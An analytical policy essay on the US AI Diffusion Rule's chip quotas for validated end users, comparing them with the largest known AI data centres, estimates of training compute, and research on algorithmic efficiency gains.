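A company that needed more chips than a country allocation could supply had to become a validated end user, a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance so that exporters can ship to its data centres without a licence for each order. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule divided it into national and universal categories. A national validated end user could build data centres in one named country, up to a fixed quota of total processing performance (TPP). A universal validated end user could build them anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but could put only a limited share of its total TPP in capped countries. Only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or a listed ally were eligible for universal status.

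BIS deliberately exempted approved cloud companies' chips from counting toward country allocations, in exchange for security conditions. Rhodium Group wrote that capped countries could therefore "circumvent the compute cap" by working with these companies.

### A fixed quota per company and per country

The quota for national validated end users rose almost every quarter. Every figure is a round number of H100s at BIS's rating of 15,825.

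| Quarter | Quota in TPP | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 Q1 to Q4 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

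Each figure caps the company's total installed base in that country, not the amount it could add. A company with 60,000 H100s in India in the second quarter of 2025 could have bought another 20,000 in the third. The cap rises by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter, and stays at 320,000 throughout 2027.

Approval initially gave companies little advantage. In the first quarter of 2025, an approved company could have had 40,000 H100s, while companies without approval could in principle have shared their country's quota of 50,000. But that quarter ended before exporters had to comply with the rule.

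A company needed a separate authorisation for each country, and the quota applied separately in each. A company approved in both India and Brazil could therefore have had 320,000 H100s in each by 2027. Four approved companies in Malaysia could together have had 1.28 million H100s in 2027, more than 25 times the country allocation.

BIS did more to stop approved companies from pooling their chips than to stop small buyers from doing so. Without permission, approved companies could not train a closed model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more in a capped country, or rent out chips for such training to a company based outside the United States and the listed allies. The quota was partly a backstop, limiting how large a model one company could train if it broke its promise to follow these restrictions.

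Getting national status was harder than getting universal status. BIS planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and it promised not to add conditions beyond the published ones. It set no deadline for national applications and could add conditions depending on the country.

BIS was also inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. One part of the regulation let US officials seek assurances from the host government before approving a company. The guidelines for approved companies, in a supplement to the same regulation, made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. CSIS reports that BIS "strongly encouraged" applicants to get such assurances first. If an arrangement was required, a company with excellent security could still have been ineligible because its government had none with the United States.

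### Twelve months behind the largest clusters

BIS set the quotas at cluster sizes "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what it thought the most advanced models would need. It wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before clusters of that size spread around the world. It said the numbers came from an extensive analysis but did not publish it.

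Readers can still infer the forecast from the quotas by looking four quarters ahead in the schedule. If the early 2026 quota of 120,000 H100s was 12 months behind the frontier, BIS expected the most advanced models to need about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. By the same reasoning, the early 2027 quota of 320,000 implies that BIS expected them to need about that many in early 2026. That is growth of about 2.7 times in a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months.

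Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence, has a dated record of the largest known AI site. The comparison with BIS's implied forecast, in H100-equivalents, looks like this:

| Quarter | Frontier cluster implied by BIS | Largest site, start of quarter | Largest site, end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
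| 2025 Q2 | 170,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 220,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 270,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 320,000 | 470,000 | 690,000 |

BIS's forecast was only somewhat low for most of 2025, but the largest sites far exceeded it in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, had 1,019,000. The company quota for that quarter would have been 270,000, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

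That ratio makes the schedule look worse than it was. BIS was aiming for a delay, and when the largest site doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI finds, a quota exactly 12 months behind is only about 30 percent of the current record. It's fairer to ask when the largest site first passed each quota:

- The 100,000 for the last quarter of 2025 matches Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceXAI site, in September 2024. That is 13 months before the quarter began.
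- The largest site passed 220,000, the quota for the third quarter of 2026, by June 2025, about 12 months earlier.
- It passed 320,000, the quota for 2027, by October 2025, between 14 and 15 months before the start of that year.

So the delay at the start of each quarter would have been close to what BIS intended, at least until 2027. The schedule fails in that year because the quota stays flat. By December 2027 the quota would have been 26 months behind, and Epoch AI projects a site of 3.5 million H100-equivalents in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, for that November. BIS probably expected growth to continue. It had declined to set numbers beyond 2027, citing uncertainty about security needs and the AI industry, and may have been cautious about 2027 for the same reason.

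This test is inexact because BIS was forecasting the cluster needed to train a model, whereas Epoch AI measures whole sites. Epoch AI usually treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. A site can also run many jobs at once instead of one large training run, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The clusters that companies used for training may therefore have been closer to BIS's forecast than the table suggests.

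The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could erase some of the differences in 2025, but not the fivefold gap in November 2026.

The quota for the end of 2025 was 100,000 H100s, a size that Colossus 1, the largest US cluster in 2024, had already reached by that September, according to Epoch AI. CSIS described the quota as three times the size of Colossus, which made the early quotas look more generous than they were.

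Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, a capped country. Epoch projected that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028. With national status and no other chips in the country, G42 could just have fitted the first stage under its quota of 270,000. The second stage would have been more than six times the limit for the end of 2027.

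The other project is a site in Johor, Malaysia, run by the data centre company DayOne. By January 2026 it had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the quota of a single approved company. Several owners could have divided the chips between them, but CSIS expected DayOne to lease much of its new capacity to ByteDance, which BIS would have refused because it is Chinese.

### Shares of a company's own total

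BIS set limits for universal validated end users as percentages of their total computing power, not as a fixed quota. This total was the aggregate TPP of all the top-category chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide. A company could put at most 25 percent of the total in capped countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States. A Japanese company had no minimum share to keep in Japan, as long as at least 75 percent of its TPP was in the United States or the listed allies.

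Suppose an American cloud company owns 1 million H100-equivalents, or 15.825 billion TPP, and then doubles its fleet.

| Limit, in H100-equivalents | Fleet of 1 million | Fleet of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Maximum in all capped countries together | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Maximum in any one capped country | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| For comparison: a national validated end user in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

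With the smaller fleet, the company could put 70,000 chips in each of three capped countries and 40,000 across the others. If it used this full allowance of 250,000, it could put at most another 250,000 in the listed allies, because half the fleet had to stay at home.

Unlike the fixed national quota, the company's limit in each country grows with its fleet. But once the company has 70,000 chips in India, it can add another 7,000 there only if it expands its whole fleet by 100,000, with the other 93,000 going to other countries.

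Most universal companies would have had a lower limit in any one country than a national validated end user. In 2027, a universal company would have needed a fleet of about 4.6 million H100-equivalents for its 7 percent limit to match the national validated end user's quota. Universal status had the advantages that one authorisation covered most of the world and that the limits could keep rising.

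A smaller company from an allied country might have preferred national to universal status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on its web page for exporters that companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply for national status, "with certain limitations". A French company with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 of them in India as a universal validated end user, but as a national one its quota there would have been 120,000 in early 2026. BIS did not explain whether a company could have universal status and also apply for national status in the countries where it wanted to build most.

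### Chip inventories

Approved companies had to file four reports on their chips each year. By 15 January and 15 July, each company had to list its current stock of chips and the dates it had received them. National validated end users also had to name their current customers. By 1 February and 1 August, each company had to file a more detailed report, broken down by chip type and facility, covering its parents and subsidiaries. That report included the chips it had bought, moved and installed, its aggregate TPP, and any chips it had lost, scrapped or sold.

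The national quota changed every quarter, but BIS would see the stock only as it stood at the end of June and December. BIS could use the dates of receipt to work out whether a company had been over its limit in March or September.

BIS could calculate the share of a universal company's TPP in a given country from the company's February and August filings, which reported both its TPP in that country and its total TPP. BIS checked only on those two dates whether a company was keeping half its TPP at home. An American company could apparently have had 55 percent of its TPP abroad in October, provided it was back to 50 percent by February.

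BIS set no measuring date for the other two limits. It only barred companies from moving or installing more than those shares. If the company with 1 million chips scrapped 200,000 old ones in Texas, its 70,000 chips in India would go from 7 percent of its fleet to 8.75 percent, even though it had sent no more there. The company presumably couldn't have added chips in India, but it is unclear whether it would have had to remove any.

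BIS also seems to have made a mistake in describing the fuller count. Read literally, the paragraph on installed chips excludes "countries not listed" among the allies, which would leave out the capped countries, which were the ones BIS was worried about. In the next paragraph, BIS asks for a breakdown of total computing power everywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so it would have received at least part of the missing information.

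A universal company had to tell BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another. All approved companies had to report thefts and losses in transit within 30 days, keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them.

In addition to companies' own reports, BIS required applicants for national status to explain how they could verify that the chips were still in the approved country, for example from "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping time is how long a computer takes to answer a signal. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a very quick answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the computer is near Kuala Lumpur. A slow answer is inconclusive, because the network may just be slow.

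### Objections from Oracle and Microsoft

Two American cloud companies publicly criticised the limits but disagreed about how much of the rule to keep. In *America Last?*, Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), attacked what he called the "50/25/7 percent" rule. Because 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6, he argued that the limits effectively reduced 143 capped countries to three and a half and that most would get no chips from approved American companies.

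The division is correct, but a company would have used up its 25 percent after three or four countries only if it had put the maximum in each. It could have put 2 percent of its chips in each of twelve countries. Other approved companies would also have had their own 25 percent.

Glueck made a better argument about how the limits grew. If a certain number of chips in a country is dangerous, he wrote, it doesn't become safe because the owner has installed more chips in the United States. Even chips that an American company used for video games or office software would have increased the number it could send abroad.

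Oracle's data centres show how this could have worked. In April 2026, Epoch AI's records had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene and 84,000 at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia, so Batam had about 25 percent of the two sites' total. If Batam stayed the same size, Abilene's growth would have cut that share to less than 8 percent by late November. Oracle also has chips that Epoch AI does not track, so Batam's real share of Oracle's total would have been lower on both dates.

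BIS did not explain why it chose 25, 7 and 50 percent, but it wrote that American developers might need large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that chips could be stolen or diverted even in an allied country with good controls. Limits based on shares make some sense given these two concerns, since a company could expand in capped countries only by adding at least three times as much computing power in the United States and the listed allies. The limits also roughly matched the existing distribution of AI data centres.

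But the shares do not fit well with BIS's other aim of keeping clusters a year behind the frontier. A company with 10 million H100-equivalents could have put 700,000 in one capped country, more than twice the national quota for 2027. BIS would then have had to rely on the ban on training the largest models and on its inspections.

Oracle also objected to the security conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described universal companies as "highly trusted", but by CSIS's count they still had to meet 19 requirements. The most expensive was probably a set of controls based on FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. According to Glueck, no data centre abroad could comply, because one of the controls requires a location under US jurisdiction.

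That reading is probably too strict. BIS asked for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, and a literal location requirement would have made it pointless to approve data centres abroad. BIS should still have made this clear in the regulation, since companies had to plan expensive buildings to comply with it.

In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck had already argued, based on a draft, that BIS should regulate only the very largest data centres, because they use so much electricity that nobody could hide them. Epoch AI's work partly supports him, since Epoch finds these sites without special legal powers. But it has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts, and the servers for a country's whole allocation of H100s would need only about 64 megawatts. Satellite images also can't show who is renting the chips or what they are training.

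Microsoft took a more moderate position in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a post by its president, Brad Smith, on 27 February 2025. The company supported the security standards and the restrictions on use, and asked for more money for the Commerce Department to process applications and enforce the rule. It wanted the government to drop only the numerical limits.

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected a "solid majority" of its computing power to stay there. It did not claim that it was about to reach those limits, but argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India no longer trusted that they could buy enough computing power later, and would look for other suppliers. That is hard to check from outside, but it is a reasonable concern for a business that sells long-term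 contracts, because a limit can put off customers years before the company reaches it.

BIS's partial answer was that it placed no new restrictions on using AI models over the internet, so a Polish company could still have used a model running in Virginia. Microsoft replied in effect that distance matters, because customers want fast responses from nearby data centres. This argument is stronger for voice calls, where a delay of a tenth of a second matters, than for reports that take a model a minute to write.

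Both companies warned that the limits would help China. Smith compared the situation to the rise of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier (The National, 2025). CSIS was less worried about the near term. In February 2025, it judged that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, was at least one or two generations behind in performance and manufacturing and couldn't soon replace Nvidia's chips. The 5G comparison would have become more relevant the longer the limits lasted.

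Oracle had more to lose from the rule than most companies. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to take it over the 7 percent limit, and it could have stayed within the limit only by expanding faster elsewhere. By contrast, Anthropic, which rents its computing power from cloud companies, called the framework "essential" and asked the government to strengthen it.

When BIS replaced the quotas in November 2026, it was much more lenient towards American companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries does not apply to qualifying buyers with a US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

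## How much model training each quota allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the quotas because of the models that large clusters could train. TPP measures a cluster's speed, but how much training the cluster can do also depends on how long it runs. A cluster that runs for a year does as much arithmetic as one four times as fast that runs for three months. Comparing the quotas with real models therefore requires converting TPP into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

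### From speed to training compute

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives back the speed in trillions of operations a second. The other two factors are the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that a real training run achieves:

operations = (aggregate TPP × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ bit length) × utilisation × seconds

Dividing the H100's total processing performance of 15,824 by 16 gives 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, one chip does about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

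Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent utilisation for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. A 90-day training run is fairly short, since BIS wrote that training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips "over a period of several months or more".

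With these assumptions, the limits in the rule come to:

| Limit | TPP | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 years |
| Certificate to BIS for a buyer in a listed ally | 253,000,000 | 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 183 days |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 73 days |
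| Capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 59 days |
| Capped country with the full increase | 1,580,000,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 9.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9 days |

The last column uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations because the same rule controlled AI models trained with at least that many. A universal validated end user with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in a single capped country, enough for 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

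BIS was right that small orders fall well below what the most advanced models need, since 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is about a twentieth of 10<sup>26</sup>. That was still enough for a very good model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, released three weeks before the rule. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. 1,700 H100s would take about 68 days to run for the same number of chip-hours.

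### Other assumptions

The results are only as good as the three assumptions, and all three vary a lot in practice.

| Assumptions | Small orders | Capped country | Approved company, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 40 percent, 90 days | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 16 bits, 20 percent, 90 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
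| 16 bits, 40 percent, 180 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 8 bits, 40 percent, 90 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 8 bits, 30 percent, 90 days | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 8 bits, 40 percent, 180 days | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

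With the same TPP, one country's allocation allowed between 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an eightfold range. Only the pessimistic case, which assumes half the usual utilisation, falls below 10<sup>26</sup>, and a developer could still reach 10<sup>26</sup> in that case by training for 117 days instead of 90.

The 8-bit rows show a mismatch between BIS's two measures. TPP accounts for bit length, but BIS didn't mention bit length when it explained in the preamble how to count training operations. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training would therefore have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in half the time on the same chips, without necessarily producing a better model.

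### Comparison with the control on model weights

The rule controlled chips and also model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An exporter needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training it took 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient was a company from a capped country. Models that the developer had published for anyone to download were exempt.

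BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weaker models were already stored all over the world, so it was too late to control them. Government experts also agreed that the next generation, trained with that many operations, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security, such as developing weapons.

By this measure, a company with the full country allocation of 790 million TPP in one cluster could have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. Reaching that level in 90 days would have taken 514 million TPP, or 65 percent of the allocation. Yet BIS wrote that the allocation would let buyers develop any models "short of the frontier".

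The allocation was for a whole country, so splitting it among many owners would have slowed each one's training. Ten owners with equal shares would each have needed 19 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. But BIS did not require any sharing, and in many countries two or three large buyers would have been more likely. In the earlier example of a country with four orders, the cloud company had 20,000 licensed H100s and the telecoms company 25,000. Each could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> alone in under five months.

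The allocation also covered three years, so a country that bought chips at a steady rate would have reached 514 million TPP only after about 23 months, near the end of 2026. BIS expected the most advanced models to be much larger by then, because leading developers were increasing their scale by "several multiples each year".

BIS's forecast supports this reply. The company quotas imply that BIS expected the most advanced models to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. Running for 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, those clusters would perform 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 9.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A full country allocation would be 42 percent of the first cluster and 16 percent of the second. So "short of the frontier" was accurate if BIS meant the largest models anyone was training.

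But that means the frontier was different from the level of training compute that BIS considered dangerous. BIS had said that models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations were dangerous enough for a worldwide licence requirement, yet its allocation let one buyer in a capped country train such a model. The control on weights would not have prevented this, because it applied only when someone moved the weights abroad or transferred them to another company. A developer could have trained a model and used it on its own servers without doing either. BIS could have added a ban on such training to individual licences, as it did in its standard conditions for approved companies.

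BIS also designed the threshold to move. It exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published model, so the effective threshold would have risen as better models were published. Buyers could train a published model further without triggering the control, up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would have needed almost a year to perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Many organisations in capped countries would have found further training a more sensible use of their chips than training a new model from scratch.

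### How well training compute tracks capability

All these comparisons assume that a model's training compute is a good guide to what it can do. BIS said in the preamble that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture", but architectures and training methods were going to change over three years. Developers can improve AI models by finding more efficient algorithms as well as by using more compute, as Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes, but the quotas limited only compute.

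Before the rule came out, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already called compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and predicted that efficiency gains would weaken the link between compute and risk over time, though perhaps gradually. It recommended using compute thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. A chip quota can't work that way because it determines whether the buyer gets the chips, with no closer look afterwards.

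By the end of 2026 the link had weakened a great deal. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as writing that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

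A full country allocation would thus have provided enough computation in 59 days to train most of that year's Claude models. According to a writer quoted by Willison (2025) in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model but that future models would be "much bigger". Many of those later models may well have been bigger but still below 10<sup>26</sup>.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He had previously guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 8 bits, using about 50,000 H100s. That many H100s is almost exactly a country allocation, and the formula above gives the same number of operations for 90 days. After Kaplan's post, he cut the guess to about 25,000 H100s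 at 16 bits, which would do 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days.

Nesov also thinks Anthropic's next large model might take 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. Training it on one country allocation would take 2.4 years, so on his numbers the allocation would still have been too small for the very largest runs.

Anthropic has concluded that 10<sup>26</sup> is too high a threshold for regulating developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending 10<sup>25</sup> since June. He acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. BIS's small-order limit would look much less cautious against that threshold, because a buyer could have reached 10<sup>25</sup> with one year's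 small orders in 172 days, or in 86 days at 8 bits.

### Measuring the efficiency gains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute for a given level of capability falls. Individual tests of AI models are of little use for this because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

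C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation had the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before (e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6).

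If that rate applied to every size of model and continued beyond the period of the study, the compute needed to match a 10<sup>26</sup> model from January 2025 would fall like this:

| January | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,500 |
| 2026 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 |
| 2027 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 900 |
| 2028 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 150 |

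A buyer with 1,700 H100s could have trained such a model from about late August 2026 without applying for a licence. By the end of the allocation period, 150 H100s would have been enough, which is fewer than the roughly 200 at which an exporter had to notify BIS before shipping.

The table is much more precise than the evidence behind it. The three Llama generations gave very different values of k, and Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of between 1 and 50 times. The date for the small-order buyer could therefore be as early as October 2025, or might never come. For the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

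Small buyers would probably also gain less than the table implies. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little for small training runs and more for large ones. In its made-up example, a technique saves 10 percent at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Ho and colleagues assumed the gain was the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it.

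Some evidence from very small models supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, far below 6. The experiment left out the labs' private methods and reinforcement learning, so it probably understates the total gain, though a small buyer in a capped country might not have had the private methods either.

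BIS made a similar point about published models, which it thought were behind the best closed ones partly because of "proprietary algorithmic advances". A company in Brazil with 50,000 H100s could have matched the computation used to train a 2026 Claude model, but it would not have had Anthropic's methods. How soon it could match the model's performance would have depended on how quickly those methods became public, leaked or were rediscovered.

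Efficiency gains also put a practical limit on the length of a run. Suppose a developer has a fixed cluster and a deadline, and can adopt new methods only at the start of a run. Starting earlier allows a longer run but with older methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best length is 1 ÷ ln 6 years, or about 200 days, so the 180-day rows above are fairly realistic. The buyer with 1,700 H100s would do better to wait for better methods and then train an equally good model much faster than to spend 4.7 years on a 10<sup>26</sup> run.

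### The case for limiting totals anyway

Kaplan's figures undermine the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold more than they undermine the chip quotas. The threshold applied to the operations that went into one model, while the quotas limited all the chips in a country or company, whatever the owners used them for. A developer may never use most of its chips in the final training run.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a run. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. BIS's count of training operations left out collecting and preparing data, so a developer could have used a lot of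 compute for this work without getting closer to the threshold, though the chips would still have counted towards the quota.

The experiments matter because they produce better algorithms. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, but it treats compute for experiments as one of the inputs. If that is right, a chip quota limits the size of a country's models and also slows its progress in algorithms. The effect on algorithms would be weaker for a company that copies methods from elsewhere.

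Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability to a model of a given size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating huge numbers of attempted answers, which chips in several data centres can do in parallel. A limit on total TPP would therefore cover this work, but a limit on the size of a single cluster would miss some of it.

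The share of compute available for the final training run varies by company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for research on making models more capable, which includes much more than the final run. If a developer owned a full country allocation and could spare a quarter of it for the final run, it would need about 234 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, instead of 59. The 59-day figure assumes that the whole allocation goes to the run, which few companies would choose because they also need compute for experiments and customers.

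Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of compute as one of three measures worth publishing, along with the share of research that AI does and the oversight of AI agents.

A country that downloaded or stole a finished model would still need chips to run it. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Nesov guesses that Opus 4 has about 450 billion active parameters, which means 900 billion operations per token. At 40 percent utilisation, a full country allocation could then produce about 22 million tokens a second, equivalent to about 440,000 copies of the model each producing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, since processing prompts also takes computing power and memory often slows the chips down. But the total would still rise with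 the number of chips, so the quota would limit how many users a country could serve or how many AI agents it could run at once.

BIS did not rely much on this argument, since its main concern was training.

As training becomes more efficient, a quota can preserve a lead much longer than it can keep a particular capability out of reach. If everyone can use the same better methods, a developer with 30 times as many chips stays ahead. But the smaller developer also improves, and eventually reaches any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one.

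The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long the lead would be. In November 2026, Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, had almost 30 times the computing power of a full country allocation. Assume that the site and a developer with the allocation had the same methods and used all their chips for training. At a sixfold gain each year, the developer would reach the site's current level in about 1.9 years (ln 30 ÷ ln 6), or in about 1.5 years at a ninefold gain.

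That is longer than the 12-month gap BIS wanted between the frontier and approved companies, and the gap was likely to grow. The allocation was fixed, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a country had bought the same TPP every quarter, its share of world sales would have fallen by 84 percent in two years.

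## The same quota filled with different chips

The quota of 790 million TPP limited the total peak arithmetic speed of the chips a country could get. The number of chips, their memory and their electricity use depended on which chip model the country's companies bought. This table shows the quota filled with one model at a time.

| Chip | TPP of each | Number of chips | Memory bandwidth (petabytes a second) | 16-bit speed (10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) | 4-bit speed (10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) | Power (megawatts) |
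|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 49,900 | 167 | 49.4 | No 4-bit mode | 35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 49,900 | 240 | 49.4 | No 4-bit mode | 35 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 38,000 | 228 | 49.4 | No 4-bit mode | 38 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 19,800 | 158 | 49.4 | 198 | 24 |
| Nvidia GB300 (per GPU) | 60,000 | 13,200 | 105 | 32.9 | 198 | 18 |

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. The power column includes only the chips' maximum rated power, not the power used by the rest of the server or the cooling.

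All the speeds are peak figures for dense matrices. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists speeds for sparse matrices, with a note that the dense speeds are half as high. Nvidia lists the same speeds for the H200. For the MI325X, AMD gives 2.6 quadrillion operations a second at 8 bits, and Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, gives half that at 16 bits. The GB300 speeds are Nvidia's totals for a rack of 72 GPUs, divided by 72.

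Published figures for the B200's 16-bit speed differ. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gives 2,500 trillion operations a second, which the table uses, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 2,250 trillion. Both give 10,000 trillion at 4 bits, and since the highest rating counts, the TPP is 40,000 either way.

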